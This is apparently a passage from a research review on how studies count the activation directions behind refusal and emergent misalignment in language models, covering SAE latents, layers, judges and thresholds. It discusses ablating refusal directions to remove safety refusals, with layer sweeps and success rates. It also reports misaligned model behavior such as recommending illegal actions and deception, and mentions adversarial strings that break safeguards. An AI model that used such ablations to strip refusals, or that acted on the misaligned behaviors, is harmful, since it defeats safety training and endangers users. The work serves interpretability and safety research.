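| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62% | 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 25% | 23% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16% | 25% |

A latent's rank by activation change didn't predict how well it steered, so there is no reason to expect a cutoff on that ranking to capture the strong latents. The latents' descriptions predicted steering better. Random latents from the same top 200 almost never induced coherent misalignment, so the misalignment isn't just a side effect of steering. But choosing latents by description makes the count depend partly on what whoever reads the descriptions expects misalignment to look like.

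For Llama and Qwen, Vetter and colleagues used the same SAEs and layers as Arditi and Chen, so the two lists of latents can be compared. Three of the four successful Llama latents were on the earlier list, but only one of the five Qwen latents was. The teams used different training data, averaged over different tokens and used different baselines. Arditi and Chen compared the misaligned model with the original and noticed that many of their latents also rose after training on good medical advice. Vetter and colleagues compared the misaligned model with a model trained on good advice, which removes changes that both kinds of training cause.

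### Naming parts and sizing an intervention

SAEs are most useful for separating components that a single misalignment score combines. When Wang and colleagues steered GPT-4o with the toxic persona latent, it recommended more illegal actions but did not make more factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm latent did increase factual errors. A dense direction computed from a misaligned-or-not label would blend these components. Individual latents can also provide early warning of misalignment. When only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, the toxic persona latent became substantially more active, even though the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test.

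The number of latents is a poor guide to how much an intervention has to remove. Arditi and Chen zeroed all ten of their selected latents at one layer in each model, and misalignment fell significantly but not to zero. Vetter and colleagues reduced the misalignment rate in Gemma 2 to about 1% by steering against a single latent. The models and interventions differ, so this isn't a fair comparison of ten latents with one, but it does show that finding ten latents doesn't mean an intervention has to remove ten directions.

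In Qwen and Gemma 2, steering against the latent that most strongly induced misalignment did not consistently fix the misaligned models across types of training data. Some of the best repairs used latents that fine-tuning had suppressed, and a search for latents that became more active would not count these. In Llama, adding back one such latent, for statements about being an assistant, cut misalignment after training on bad medical data from 23% to under 2%.

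## How layer and token position change the count

Arditi and Chen zeroed ten misalignment latents at a single layer, and both models still gave some misaligned answers. Other latents could have caused the remaining misalignment, or later layers could have restored what the edit removed. If later layers restored it, a researcher who kept removing more directions until the misalignment disappeared would get a count that depended partly on where they made the edit.

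### What changes with depth

An early layer may not have computed the behavior yet. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) compares true and false sentences such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." Both end in a period, so the activation at the period is identical before the first layer, and no method can find a direction there that separates true from false sentences. The activations can differ only after attention has brought information from earlier words to the period.

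By the last layers, activations partly reflect the words the model is about to write. Labunets found signs of this in OLMo-2 1B, which has 16 layers (numbered 0 to 15). For each harmful prompt, Labunets took one tiny training step toward a chosen first word of the reply and recorded how the prompt's activation changed. The word came from the model's own refusal, from its answer with the refusal direction ablated, or from random English text.

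At layer 15, on every dataset, the changes for refusal words overlapped more than the changes for other words with the subspace in which refusal activations vary. At layer 7, the overlap was lower and depended more on the set of prompts than on the chosen word. A researcher who decomposes refusal activations at the last layer may therefore be partly counting the ways a refusal can begin.

Later layers can also add a direction back after an experimenter removes it, because every layer adds its output to the residual stream. Suppose an activation's first coordinate carries refusal, its second carries evidence that the request is harmful, and each layer adds half of the second coordinate to the first. If the experimenter changes an activation from (3, 4) to (0, 4), the next layer turns it into (2, 4), and the layer after that turns it into (4, 4). To keep the refusal coordinate at zero, the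 experimenter has to reset it after every layer.

Vicidomini's results on truth show that layers write along directions that already carry a signal. Each layer contains a small network called an MLP. One layer after the point where truth was easiest to read, the MLP's output pushed against the truth direction. Removing the part of that output along the truth direction made truth easier to read again in 17 of 18 tests, while removing a random direction changed nothing. Because these layers weakened a signal instead of restoring one, the results are only indirect evidence that a model can rebuild a refusal signal after an edit.

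### Where a direction comes from and where it is removed

Researchers choose the layer that supplies a direction separately from the layers where they remove it. In a typical refusal experiment, they compute a difference of means at one layer and one token, then ablate that vector at every layer and every token. In the version that Wollschläger and colleagues define, the experimenter removes the direction from the activations entering each layer and again after the layer adds its output. This prevents any layer from restoring that component for later layers, although the information can still travel along other directions.

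An experiment that ablates one direction at every layer removes the same vector many times. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, so this takes at least 26 removals per token. Ablating five directions at a single layer is a different intervention, so we can learn little about which behavior is more complex by comparing the two counts.

A researcher could also compute a difference of means at every layer, which would give 28 vectors for Qwen2.5 7B. These vectors seem to be largely redundant, so they should not be counted as 28 refusal directions. Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating several differences of means from different layers suppressed refusal no better than ablating one, whereas ablating several of their representationally independent directions did suppress it better. Misalignment directions extracted layer by layer could be redundant too.

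Many of these vectors are also unusable. Wollschläger and colleagues report that for many models, especially the Qwen2.5 family, most candidate difference-of-means vectors had side effects too large for a successful ablation. One possible reason is that the experimenter removes the same vector at several layers, and a vector that separates refused from answered prompts at layer 15 may serve an unrelated purpose at layer 3.

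With 28 layers and, say, five token positions, there are 140 candidate directions, so researchers screen them. Arditi and colleagues' study used effect on behavior to do this, and Winninger's used classification accuracy.

A layer may have a usable direction even if the difference of means does not provide one. Wollschläger and colleagues report that they could choose the layer freely with their gradient search, which penalizes side effects on harmless prompts. The number of layers at which refusal appears to have a direction therefore depends on the method used to find it.

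### The layer sweep in OLMo-2 1B

Labunets extracted directions from different layers of OLMo-2 1B and measured how much ablating them reduced refusals of harmful requests. Ablating directions from layers 7–10 reduced refusals most. The effect shrank for later layers and was almost absent for early ones.

A researcher who tried only layer 2 might conclude that no single direction controls refusal in this model, while one who tried layer 8 would conclude that one does. At layer 14, a researcher might see that refusals remain and add more directions to remove them, even though a better-placed single direction would have worked.

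The weak directions from early layers also serve as a control. Removing random directions changed the behavior of one small model, Qwen3 1.7B, so in a model as small as OLMo-2 1B, removing any direction could change refusal simply by disturbing the model. But ablating the early-layer directions barely affected refusal, so disturbance alone probably doesn't explain the reductions at layers 7–10. These reductions may be overstated, because Labunets computed and tested each direction on the same prompts.

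The effect of ablation also depended on the stage of training. Labunets compared five released versions of the model, from the base model to the finished chat model. Ablation had little effect on the base model, which rarely refused anything. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly all the harmful prompts, and ablation had a clear effect, but a much smaller one than in the three later versions.

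This difference is hard to explain by the geometry, because the directions after supervised fine-tuning were already closely aligned with those of the finished model and the stable ranks were similar. Two models can therefore have nearly the same direction and variance-based count but differ a lot in how much they still refuse after the direction is removed.

### How refusal openings raise the stable rank

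Labunets also used the stable rank to study where a low count for refusal comes from. The stable rank is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values (σ²) divided by the largest σ², and it is 1 when all the rows lie along one line.

In one experiment the rows were gradients, one for each training example. Each gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the activation would most increase the loss on the first word of the refusal. At the last layer it is

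g = Wp − w_r,

where w_r is the output vector of the refusal's first word, and Wp is the average of all the output vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them. Training pushes the activation the opposite way, toward w_r.

If every refusal in the training data starts with "I", every gradient contains the same −w_r term, so the gradients tend to point in similar directions. To vary the openings, Labunets took 80 harmful prompts that the model already refused with "I" and paired them with refusals drawn from a pool of 1 to 16 openings. The stable rank of the gradients rose overall as the pool grew, at every layer from 7 to 15.

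At the last layer it quickly leveled off, and an idealized case shows why. Suppose the model is certain that the refusal will begin with "I", none of the m new openings is "I", the openings are equally common, and all the output vectors are perpendicular and of length one. Each gradient is then the vector for "I" minus the vector for one of the new openings. The first part is the same in every row, and the stable rank works out as

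2m / (m + 1).

The count is 1 for one opening, 1.6 for four and about 1.88 for 16. It can never reach 2, however varied the openings are, because the model's prediction is fixed.

The gradients had a higher stable rank in the middle of the model. Across the nine pool sizes, the stable rank at layer 7 was on average 2.27 times the stable rank at layer 15, and never less than 1.9 times. The prompts, refusals and model were the same at both layers.

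A stable rank can change like this even when no information is added or lost. For example, a matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) has squared singular values 9 and 1, so its stable rank is 10/9 ≈ 1.1. If a layer triples the second coordinate, the rows become (3, 0) and (0, 3) and the stable rank rises to 2. Stretching the coordinates also changes the count from repeated erasure.

Labunets proves that an invertible linear map can change the stable rank by a factor of at most κ², where κ is the ratio of the map's largest stretch to its smallest. This limit is loose in practice. For a 20-direction map that Labunets fitted between layers 15 and 7, κ was 15.4, so the limit was a factor of 238.

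The effect of depth also depends on what the rows contain. In a second experiment, Labunets chose groups of prompts whose refusals had between 1 and 16 different openings, and measured both the gradients and how a small training step changed the activations. From layer 15 to layer 7, the stable rank of the gradients roughly doubled again, while the stable rank of the activation changes fell by about 17% on average.

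The second experiment also measured the stable rank of the refusal activations themselves, after subtracting the average harmless activation. More varied openings raised it in the middle and late layers but left it about the same in the early ones. Ablating a single direction removed somewhat fewer refusals in the groups with higher stable ranks. The groups contained different prompts, which could explain some of this difference.

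Labunets then kept the prompts fixed and fine-tuned the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings, and compared each model at the first checkpoint where it refused at least 60% of the questions. Models trained with more openings had higher stable ranks, and ablation removed fewer of their refusals. When Labunets followed two of the models through training, the largest drop in the refusal rate was 55 percentage points with 8 openings and 37.5 with 16.

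In both cases the drop was large for only a short part of training and then shrank, so the choice of checkpoint also affects how much of the behavior a single direction seems to account for. Labunets ablated only one direction in each model, so the results don't show how many directions would have been enough.

### When a few huge coordinates dominate the variance

Some variance-based counts depend mostly on the model. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) recorded activations for words in ordinary English sentences and counted the principal components needed to explain 50% or 90% of the variance. The table gives their results for the first, middle and last layers of six models.

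| Model | Coordinates | Components for 50% (first / middle / last) | Components for 90% (first / middle / last) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 37 / 1 / 1 | 402 / 1 / 3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1,536 | 184 / 1 / 9 | 835 / 1 / 452 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 391 / 1 / 96 | 1,952 / 1 / 1,925 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 216 / 8 / 11 | 1,129 / 794 / 611 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 4,096 | 404 / 310 / 41 | 1,772 / 2,279 / 1,550 |
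| Llama-3.1 8B | 4,096 | 373 / 240 / 35 | 1,722 / 2,051 / 1,119 |

In the middle of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Pythia, one component explains at least 90% of the variance. At the same relative depth in OLMo-2 7B and Llama-3.1 8B, reaching 90% takes more than 2,000 components. The choice of threshold matters most in the middle of Gemma 2 2B, where 8 components explain half of the variance but 794 are needed to explain 90%.

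Li and Subramani trace the collapse to a few coordinates with very large values. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the largest activations reach about 8,000 in the middle layers, while in Llama-3 8B they stay around 30–40. If 1,535 coordinates each had a variance of 1, one more coordinate with a standard deviation of about 118 would account for 90% of the total variance.

The model represents more than one thing, even though a single component explains most of the variance. Li and Subramani also trained linear probes to recognize eight grammatical forms, such as plural nouns and past-tense verbs. Halfway through Qwen2.5 1.5B, these probes were right 96% of the time. One coordinate can hardly separate eight forms that well, so most of the grammatical information must lie in the small share of the variance that the component doesn't explain.

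They also report that steering works less well in layers with this kind of collapse, but their detailed results don't show it. In nearly all the models, adding a difference of means changed the predicted grammatical form in 98–100% of cases at every depth. The exception was DeBERTa-v3-Large, which shows no collapse in its middle layers, where 90% of the variance takes 635 components to explain. A classifier predicted the form from the edited activation, so the results don't show how steering would change what the models write.

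These activations came from ordinary text, but the same coordinates could distort a count for refusal. Suppose refusal varies equally along three perpendicular directions, each with a σ² of 10, which gives a stable rank of 30/10 = 3. If one huge coordinate also varies between the prompts and adds a σ² of 1,000, the stable rank falls to 1,030/1,000 = 1.03. Any method that starts from the highest-variance directions, such as Winninger's version of the feature machine, could also use its first direction for such a coordinate.

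Subtracting one activation from another removes the problem if the huge coordinate has the same value in both. That seems to have happened in Vicidomini's study of Qwen2.5 1.5B. The study used activations from near the middle of the model, where Li and Subramani found the collapse. Vicidomini decomposed the activation differences between true and false sentences that both ended in a period. The top direction separated true from false well, so it can't have been mostly an unrelated huge coordinate. Scaling every difference to the same length barely changed this direction, and the cosine between the two versions was 0.984.

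### Reading at the period or at the answer

The choice of token can change the apparent number of directions as much as the choice of layer can. Vicidomini's single axis is the top direction in a decomposition of the differences between paired true and false sentences. It is compared with a full linear probe, which can use every coordinate. If the probe separates true from false much better than the axis does, the axis is missing some of the relevant information, but if they do equally well, the researcher is likely to conclude that truth has one direction.

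Vicidomini ran this comparison on six models with two versions of the same sentences. When the sentences ended with a period, the probe's AUC was on average 0.094 higher than the axis's. Removing the period left the answer word, such as "star" or "planet", at the end and reduced the average gap to 0.016, which made truth look one-dimensional. The gap was exactly zero in one model and negative in another.

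Vicidomini's explanation is that the last activation now contains the answer word. Two sentences that end in different words therefore have different last activations, whether or not the model represents either sentence as true.

The activations before the first layer offer some support for this. With the period, the axis has an AUC of exactly 0.5 there. Without the period, its AUC averaged 0.534 across the six models, so word choice alone slightly predicted which sentences were true.

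But this leak seems too small to explain the whole change, because an AUC of 0.534 is barely better than guessing. A model might also represent, at the answer word, whether the answer fits the question, and that signal could actually be concentrated in one direction before later computation spreads it out. The gap would shrink whether the axis improved or the probe got worse, so its size doesn't distinguish these explanations. The result does show that a count at the answer word doesn't hold at the next token.

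Researchers studying refusal avoid the simplest form of this problem when they read the activation at a chat template token, which is identical for every prompt. But the last template token comes just before the reply, where the first word of a refusal has the most influence on the activation. Reading at the end of the user's request would reduce that influence, but the final word would differ between harmful and harmless prompts. Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness and refusal directions come from these two positions, so a researcher who averaged over all the tokens could combine them into one direction.

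### Correcting for the choice of the best layer

Trying many layers and reporting only the best one makes any result look better than it is. Even if no layer contained the behavior, some would score above chance by luck, and the researcher would report the highest of those scores.

Vicidomini measured how much this matters with a permutation test. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, which gives 29 sets of activations including the one before the first layer, the test works as follows:

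1. Split the sentence pairs into five groups. Compute the axis on four of them, decide which end of it means "true", and test it on the fifth. Repeat this for each group and each layer, and record the best layer's AUC.
2. Swap the labels "true" and "false" at random within each pair, so that they no longer carry information.
3. Repeat the whole procedure, including the search over layers, and record the best AUC again.
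4. Do this B times and compute

p = (1 + number of shuffled runs that match or beat the real result) / (B + 1).

On 45 pairs of common facts, the real labels gave a best AUC of 0.938, at layer 16. With shuffled labels, the best layer's AUC averaged 0.588, and 95% of runs stayed below 0.664. Picking the best layer therefore raised the AUC by an average of about 0.09 above the chance level of 0.5, even with shuffled labels. None of the 200 shuffled runs reached 0.938, so p = 1/201 ≈ 0.005. Without this test, a best-layer AUC of 0.62 would have looked like a weak truth direction, though the same search on random labels could easily have produced it.

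Swapping the labels within a pair reverses the sign of the difference d between the two activations. This does not affect the decomposition, because d and −d give the same matrix ddᵀ. The shuffled runs therefore use the same axes as the real run, and only the labels change. The test would be stricter for a difference of means, because shuffling the labels would also change the direction.

The test can show that a direction carries some information about the label, but not that one direction is enough. On a mixture of two harder sets of statements, the axis did clearly better than chance, with a p-value again of 0.005, the lowest possible with 200 shuffles. But its AUC was only 0.638, compared with 0.841 for the full probe, so it missed much of the information the probe used.

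A similar test would suit layer sweeps for refusal. The researcher would repeatedly shuffle the labels "harmful" and "harmless". After each shuffle, they would recompute the difference of means at every layer and token, ablate each resulting direction, and record the largest drop in refusals on new prompts. The drop found with the real labels would have to exceed nearly all of the drops found with shuffled labels. This test would take far more compute than Vicidomini's, because the model has to write new answers for every candidate direction in every shuffled run.

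## How judges, thresholds and test questions change the count

Most removal experiments define the count as the smallest number of directions whose removal brings the measured rate of misbehavior or refusals past a threshold. The rate depends on the scorer and the test questions, and the experimenter chooses the threshold. Changing any of the three can change the count, even if the model and the directions stay the same.

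### Opening phrases

The simplest refusal scorers look for stock phrases at the start of a reply. This worked fairly well for models such as Llama 2, which usually refused with "I can't" or "As an AI assistant". Winninger describes how it fails on newer models. The Qwen3 models begin their reasoning with "Okay" whether or not they go on to refuse, and the refusal may come more than a thousand tokens later. A scorer that reads only the opening would find no refusals in the unmodified model, so the number of refusal directions found would be zero.

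A cheerful opening can also come before a refusal. When Gemma 2 2B received a harmful request with an adversarial string attached (text chosen by an automated search to break a model's safeguards), it promised a tutorial, then declined in the next sentence. Both errors hide refusals, so they make an ablation look more complete than it was and lower the count.

Reading the whole reply fixes these errors, but some replies comply without giving any harmful help. In one of Winninger's examples, a user asked Llama 3.2 1B how to hack into a bank, and the model agreed and wrote a short program that did little except print messages. Winninger found no consensus on how to score such answers. An experimenter who counts refusals would stop removing directions at this point, while one who counts harmful answers might keep going. But removing more directions can't give a small model knowledge it never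 had.

### Trained refusal classifiers

A trained classifier can recognize refusals whose wording is not on any phrase list. Joad and colleagues used one called WildGuard to label each reply as a refusal or as compliance. With only these two labels, the classifier must put garbled text under one of them, so an edit that breaks the model can look like one that changes how often it refuses.

The choice of prompts for the steering test set the refusal rates for both harmful and harmless prompts at 50% before any steering. The test used 100 prompts of each type, 50 that the model normally refused and 50 that it normally answered.

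Some steering results need to be compared with the starting rate. Steering Gemma along the direction for incomplete requests at α = 60 gave an over-refusal rate of 47%, which is slightly below the starting rate, so it isn't evidence that steering increased over-refusal.

### Judges that score alignment and coherence

Studies of emergent misalignment mostly use a language model as the judge. In the protocol from Betley and colleagues, the judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 on alignment with human values and on coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is at least 50. Garbled text can also get a low alignment score, and the coherence requirement keeps it from being counted as misaligned.

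It also requires choosing what to divide by. Suppose an edit leaves only 40 of 100 answers coherent, and 20 of those are misaligned. The misalignment rate is 20% if you divide by all answers and 50% if you divide by the coherent ones. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a critique of how researchers measure human-like misalignment, divide by the coherent answers. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, divides by all of them. The rate over all answers falls whenever an edit damages the text, even if the surviving answers are as misaligned as before. When Nadaf steered a model too hard toward misalignment, the measured rate dropped, although 87% of the still-coherent answers were misaligned.

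A small change in the alignment cutoff can greatly change the measured misalignment rate. Gupta and colleagues had GPT-4o mini score answers from a model fine-tuned on a legal dataset. The misalignment rate was 26.87% when they counted scores below 30 and 42.00% when they also counted scores of exactly 30, which about 15% of the answers received. Nadaf's judge, a version of Qwen2.5-72B, used only about ten distinct alignment scores, so the misalignment rate mostly depended on how often it gave one particular score.

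Averaging over the scores the judge might have written largely solves this. Suppose the judge gives a 50% probability to writing 30, 30% to writing 20 and 20% to writing 40. Its most likely score is 30, but its average is

0.5 × 30 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.2 × 40 = 29.

Averages rarely land exactly on the cutoff. For the legal model, Gupta and colleagues got a rate of 32.71% under both rules.

This method needs access to the judge's token probabilities, which rules out many recent models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) used two older models as judges, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4.1-mini. It excluded the GPT-5 models and GPT-6 Astra because their interfaces return too few token probabilities or none.

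Changing the judge can affect the rate as much as changing the cutoff. On one set of answers, Gupta and colleagues measured a rate of 3.72% with GPT-4o mini and 8.02% with GPT-5 mini, both counting scores below 30. Counting scores of exactly 30 too raised the GPT-5 mini rate to 12.87%, more than three times the lowest rate for the same answers.

Winninger warns that changing the judge's system prompt can also change the score. Gupta and colleagues suspect that the standard alignment prompt biases the result by telling the judge that the evaluator is worried the model might be harmful. Domingues and colleagues used a test in which the user's last message only asks whether the model is sure. A judge shown only that message and the reply sometimes marked sensible short replies as incoherent. Coherence scores improved when the judge was also shown the original question. Because the protocol discards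 incoherent answers, leaving out the question can change which answers count toward the rate.

### Margins between fixed answers

Another approach skips the model's own answers. For each question q, the experimenter fixes one misaligned answer a⁺ and one aligned answer a⁻ of similar length, and measures how probable the model finds each of them. Nadaf's margin is

M = average of log p(a⁺ | q) − average of log p(a⁻ | q).

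The margin can detect changes too small to affect what the model usually writes, and it doesn't depend on a cutoff. But it doesn't measure whether the model would ever write either answer. In the three-organism comparison described earlier, fine-tuning favored the misaligned answer in nearly all of the fixed pairs, but only about a third of the models' own answers were misaligned.

Nadaf prefers the margin partly because judged answers did not show the expected difference in a standard comparison. Betley and colleagues had found that insecure code causes much less broad misalignment if the training examples present it as material for a security course. Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on both versions and had the judge score 400 answers from each model. The judge rated 1.8–5.2% of answers as misaligned for the models trained on plain insecure code and 4.5–8.0% for those trained on the educational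 version, which is, if anything, the opposite of what Betley and colleagues found.

The margin did separate the two datasets. Because the margin is differentiable, Nadaf could calculate how the first training step on each dataset would change it. The step on plain insecure code pushed harder toward the misaligned answers in 69% of 75 groups of related prompts. The overall difference was very unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.0001), but it was only about 7% of the push that the two datasets had in common.

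The margin result comes from the first step of training, while the judge scored answers after 375 steps, so this isn't quite a comparison of two scorers on the same models. By then, both datasets had raised the margin on average. The result is good evidence that the margin is sensitive, but weaker evidence that it would distinguish the finished models.

The margin is the log-probability of the misaligned answer minus that of the aligned answer, so it can fall even when the first term rises. If fine-tuning raises the log-probability of the misaligned answer by 10 and of the aligned answer by 12, the model has moved toward misalignment on the first term but away from it on the full margin. Nadaf found a similar split when comparing one model trained on four kinds of bad data with a merger of four separately trained models. The jointly trained model scored 12.6 higher on the misaligned term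 but 9.2 lower on the full margin. An experimenter who removed directions until the score returned to normal could therefore get a different count depending on which score they used.

### What agreement between judges is worth

Winninger used two judges for the Qwen refusal experiments, a lenient one (Mistral NeMo) and a stricter one (Gemini 2.5 Flash), because neither was clearly better. They agreed on 84% of answers, so their overall rates could differ by anywhere from 0 to 16 percentage points, depending on how many of the disagreements cancel out.

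How good 84% is depends on how common the behavior is, since two judges will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If each judge calls half the answers harmful, chance agreement is 50% and κ = 0.34 / 0.50 = 0.68, which is respectable. If each calls 10% harmful, chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%, and κ is only about 0.11. Judges who agree on 84% of answers can therefore be useful in the middle of a removal experiment but nearly useless at the end, when most answers belong to one class and the experimenter has to decide whether to stop.

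Judges can also agree with each other and still be wrong. The two judges in Domingues and colleagues' study had an average κ of 0.80 with each other across eight kinds of misbehavior, but averages of 0.59 and 0.60 with a human annotator. Agreement with the human was particularly poor for deception (0.44 and 0.36) and for answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (0.30 for both judges).

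The comparison is a bit unfair to the judges, because many difficult answers were deliberately included in the human-labeled set. It also relied on only one annotator and about 22 test answers per behavior. Still, a second judge seems a weak substitute for human labels, because two language models may well mislabel the same answers in the same way.

### One row of rates, several counts

Winninger used the feature machine, the multi-direction method from the earlier comparison, to remove one, three and five directions from Qwen3 8B, and got harmful answers at rates of 20%, 62% and 73%. The count is three directions with a threshold of 50% and five with a threshold of 70%. The method never reaches 90%. The table applies the same thresholds to all five models.

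| Model | Count at 50% | Count at 70% | Count at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 3 | 5 | not reached |
| Qwen3 14B | not reached | not reached | not reached |

These counts are approximate because the experiment didn't test two or four directions, so a count of three could really be two, and a count of five could be four. Some results also only narrowly pass the threshold. Qwen3 4B passes the 50% threshold with one direction at a rate of 0.52 ± 0.02, and Qwen3 8B passes the 70% threshold with five directions at 0.73 ± 0.03.

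The threshold also affects whether the count appears to grow with model size. Qwen3 4B needs more directions than Qwen3 1.7B at 70%, but the two need the same number at 50% and at 90%. The same experiment can therefore support the claim that refusal gets more complex in larger models or the claim that it doesn't, depending on the threshold.

### Why the measured rate may never reach zero

For emergent misalignment, the experimenter usually wants a low rate after the edit, which makes false positives a serious problem. Suppose a judge catches 90% of misaligned answers but also wrongly flags 2% of good ones. If the true rate is t, the measured rate is

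0.90t + 0.02(1 − t).

| True misalignment | Measured misalignment |
|---|---|
| 20% | 19.6% |
| 5% | 6.4% |
| 1% | 2.9% |
| 0% | 2.0% |

The judge's measured rate is nearly right when the behavior is common, but it is still 2% after an edit that removes the behavior completely. An experimenter who keeps removing directions until the rate falls below 1% will never reach that threshold, and each further direction removed will probably damage the model a little more. The count would then depend on when the experimenter gave up.

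Scoring the original model gives an estimate of this floor. Nadaf's judge flagged none of 400 answers from the unmodified Qwen2.5-14B. The floor may be higher for fine-tuned models, because they write differently from the original.

Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 harmless examples of unpopular tastes in areas such as art and music. With averaged scores, the judge marked 54 of the model's 918 coherent answers as misaligned, or 5.9%. The rate was 4.5% for a second model, fine-tuned on 200 factual answers with scatological themes. Some of these answers may be genuinely misaligned, since odd training data could weaken a model's safeguards, and the experiment can't distinguish them from judging errors. Either way, since harmless training can produce a rate of about 5%, it is hard to interpret a similar rate as damage left over from harmful training.

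The size of this baseline depends on the harmless data. Domingues and colleagues trained control models mostly on the same prompts as their misaligned models, but with good answers, and misbehavior fell slightly on average. A matched control like this would give a much better stopping point than an arbitrary 1% or 5%.

### What zero misaligned answers can rule out

Even a measured rate of zero leaves room for some misalignment. If the true rate is p and the answers are independent, the chance of seeing no misaligned answers in 400 is (1 − p)⁴⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

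p = 1 − 0.05^(1/400) ≈ 0.75%.

A model that gives 400 clean answers could still misbehave as often as about once in 133 answers, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 400 answers, a rate of 0.1% would usually look the same as a rate of zero.

The answers are rarely independent. Experimenters often get 400 answers by asking eight questions 50 times each. Some questions elicit misaligned answers and others don't, so the 50 answers to one question tend to resemble each other. In one misaligned model, Nadaf measured rates of misaligned answers from zero on some questions to nearly half on others. Asking a question with a low rate another 50 times would provide very little information about the rates on the other questions.

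A standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per question and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same question. With m = 50 and ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 5.9, so 400 answers carry about as much information as 68 independent ones. If none were misaligned, the true rate could still be as high as 4.3%. If all 50 answers to a given question were always of the same kind, there would be only eight independent observations, and the limit would rise to 31%.

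Nadaf treats each group of related prompts as one observation, which can change whether a result is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. In a test of whether restricting where fine-tuning could write had reduced misalignment, p was 0.033 when every row of data counted separately and 0.052 when each group counted once.

### Eight questions or 48

Nadaf points out that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6% of the time on a set of 48 that they had fixed in advance. If the threshold is 10%, the model fails on the first set and there is at least one direction to remove, but it passes on the second set before any direction is removed, so the count is zero.

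A larger set of test questions helps only if it covers the behaviors that matter. Domingues and colleagues' benchmark, EMERGE, has 3,202 items covering hallucination, sycophancy, deception, discrimination, dangerous content, abusive content, hostility to humans, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and tested the resulting 104 models on topics outside the training data.

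For each behavior, they compared the misbehavior rate before fine-tuning, r, with the rate afterward, r′:

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r).

A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model now always misbehaves. The division makes behaviors with different starting rates easier to compare, but it can make a change look large. Gemma 4 31B failed 70% of the deception items before fine-tuning. Its failure rate rose by an average of about 12 percentage points, but its average shift was 0.425 because the rate could rise by at most 30 points.

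Rates on the familiar eight questions correlated at 0.84 with the average shift across behaviors, so they captured the overall size of the change. They were much worse at showing which behaviors had changed. Models trained on insecure code averaged 0% on the eight questions, though discrimination had shifted by 0.18. Models trained on bad math also averaged 0%, though deception had shifted by 0.31. An experimenter using only these questions would find nothing to remove in either case.

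Domingues and colleagues found the same thing when they compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates on the eight questions. Half of the 1,317 pairs differed by at least 0.28 on some behavior, about four times what resampling the test items would produce. Two edits could therefore reduce that rate equally but leave quite different problems.

EMERGE is less sensitive to cutoffs than the earlier results might suggest. When the eight base models were ranked by susceptibility under 15 combinations of alignment and coherence thresholds, only neighbors in the middle of the ranking swapped places. The scores typically varied by 3–12%, except for one model whose score was almost zero. Averaging judge scores and measuring changes from a baseline probably both contribute to this stability. However, a stable ranking is of limited use for counting directions, because the experimenter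 still has to choose an absolute level at which to stop.

### Eight behaviors with an effective dimension of 1.6

Domingues and colleagues also calculated the effective number of dimensions of the eight shifts, and the pooled figure is about 1.6. The calculation uses no activations, so this does not mean that emergent misalignment has one or two directions.

It starts with one list of eight shifts for each of the 104 fine-tuned models. For each dataset, the researchers subtract the average list, then pool the results and compute the correlations between behaviors. The effective dimension comes from the eigenvalues λ of the correlation matrix:

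effective dimension = (sum of λ)² / (sum of λ²).

The count would be 1 if all eight behaviors were perfectly correlated and 8 if they were uncorrelated. For eight behaviors, the formula is equivalent to 8 / (1 + 7c), where c is the average squared correlation between pairs of behaviors. A count of 1.6 means that c ≈ 0.57, so a typical correlation is about 0.76 in magnitude.

Much of this correlation may reflect that some models are easier to corrupt than others. Subtracting each dataset's average leaves the differences between the eight models trained on it. Ministral 3 14B had the largest average shift on all eight behaviors, while Qwen3.8 27B had almost none. Contrasts like this make the behaviors look closely linked, regardless of what happens inside either model. Ministral also lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of general ability, so its high scores may partly reflect lost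 competence.

The number of score dimensions can be smaller than the number of directions. Suppose a model has two perpendicular directions, and each raises all eight misbehavior rates equally. The scores would vary along only one dimension, but an experimenter would have to remove both directions to eliminate their effect.

The effective dimension can also be larger than the number of directions. Suppose a single direction causes deception at low strength and abusive content only at high strength. Three models with increasing amounts of this direction might have deception shifts of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.6, and abuse shifts of 0, 0 and 0.3. The correlation between the two behaviors is then 0.5, the eigenvalues are 1.5 and 0.5, and the effective dimension is 4 / 2.5 = 1.6.

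## How many directions carry emergent misalignment

Published estimates of how many directions carry emergent misalignment range from one to ten, even without counting the persona latents from sparse autoencoders. The studies rarely use the same model, layer or test, so their numbers are hard to compare directly.

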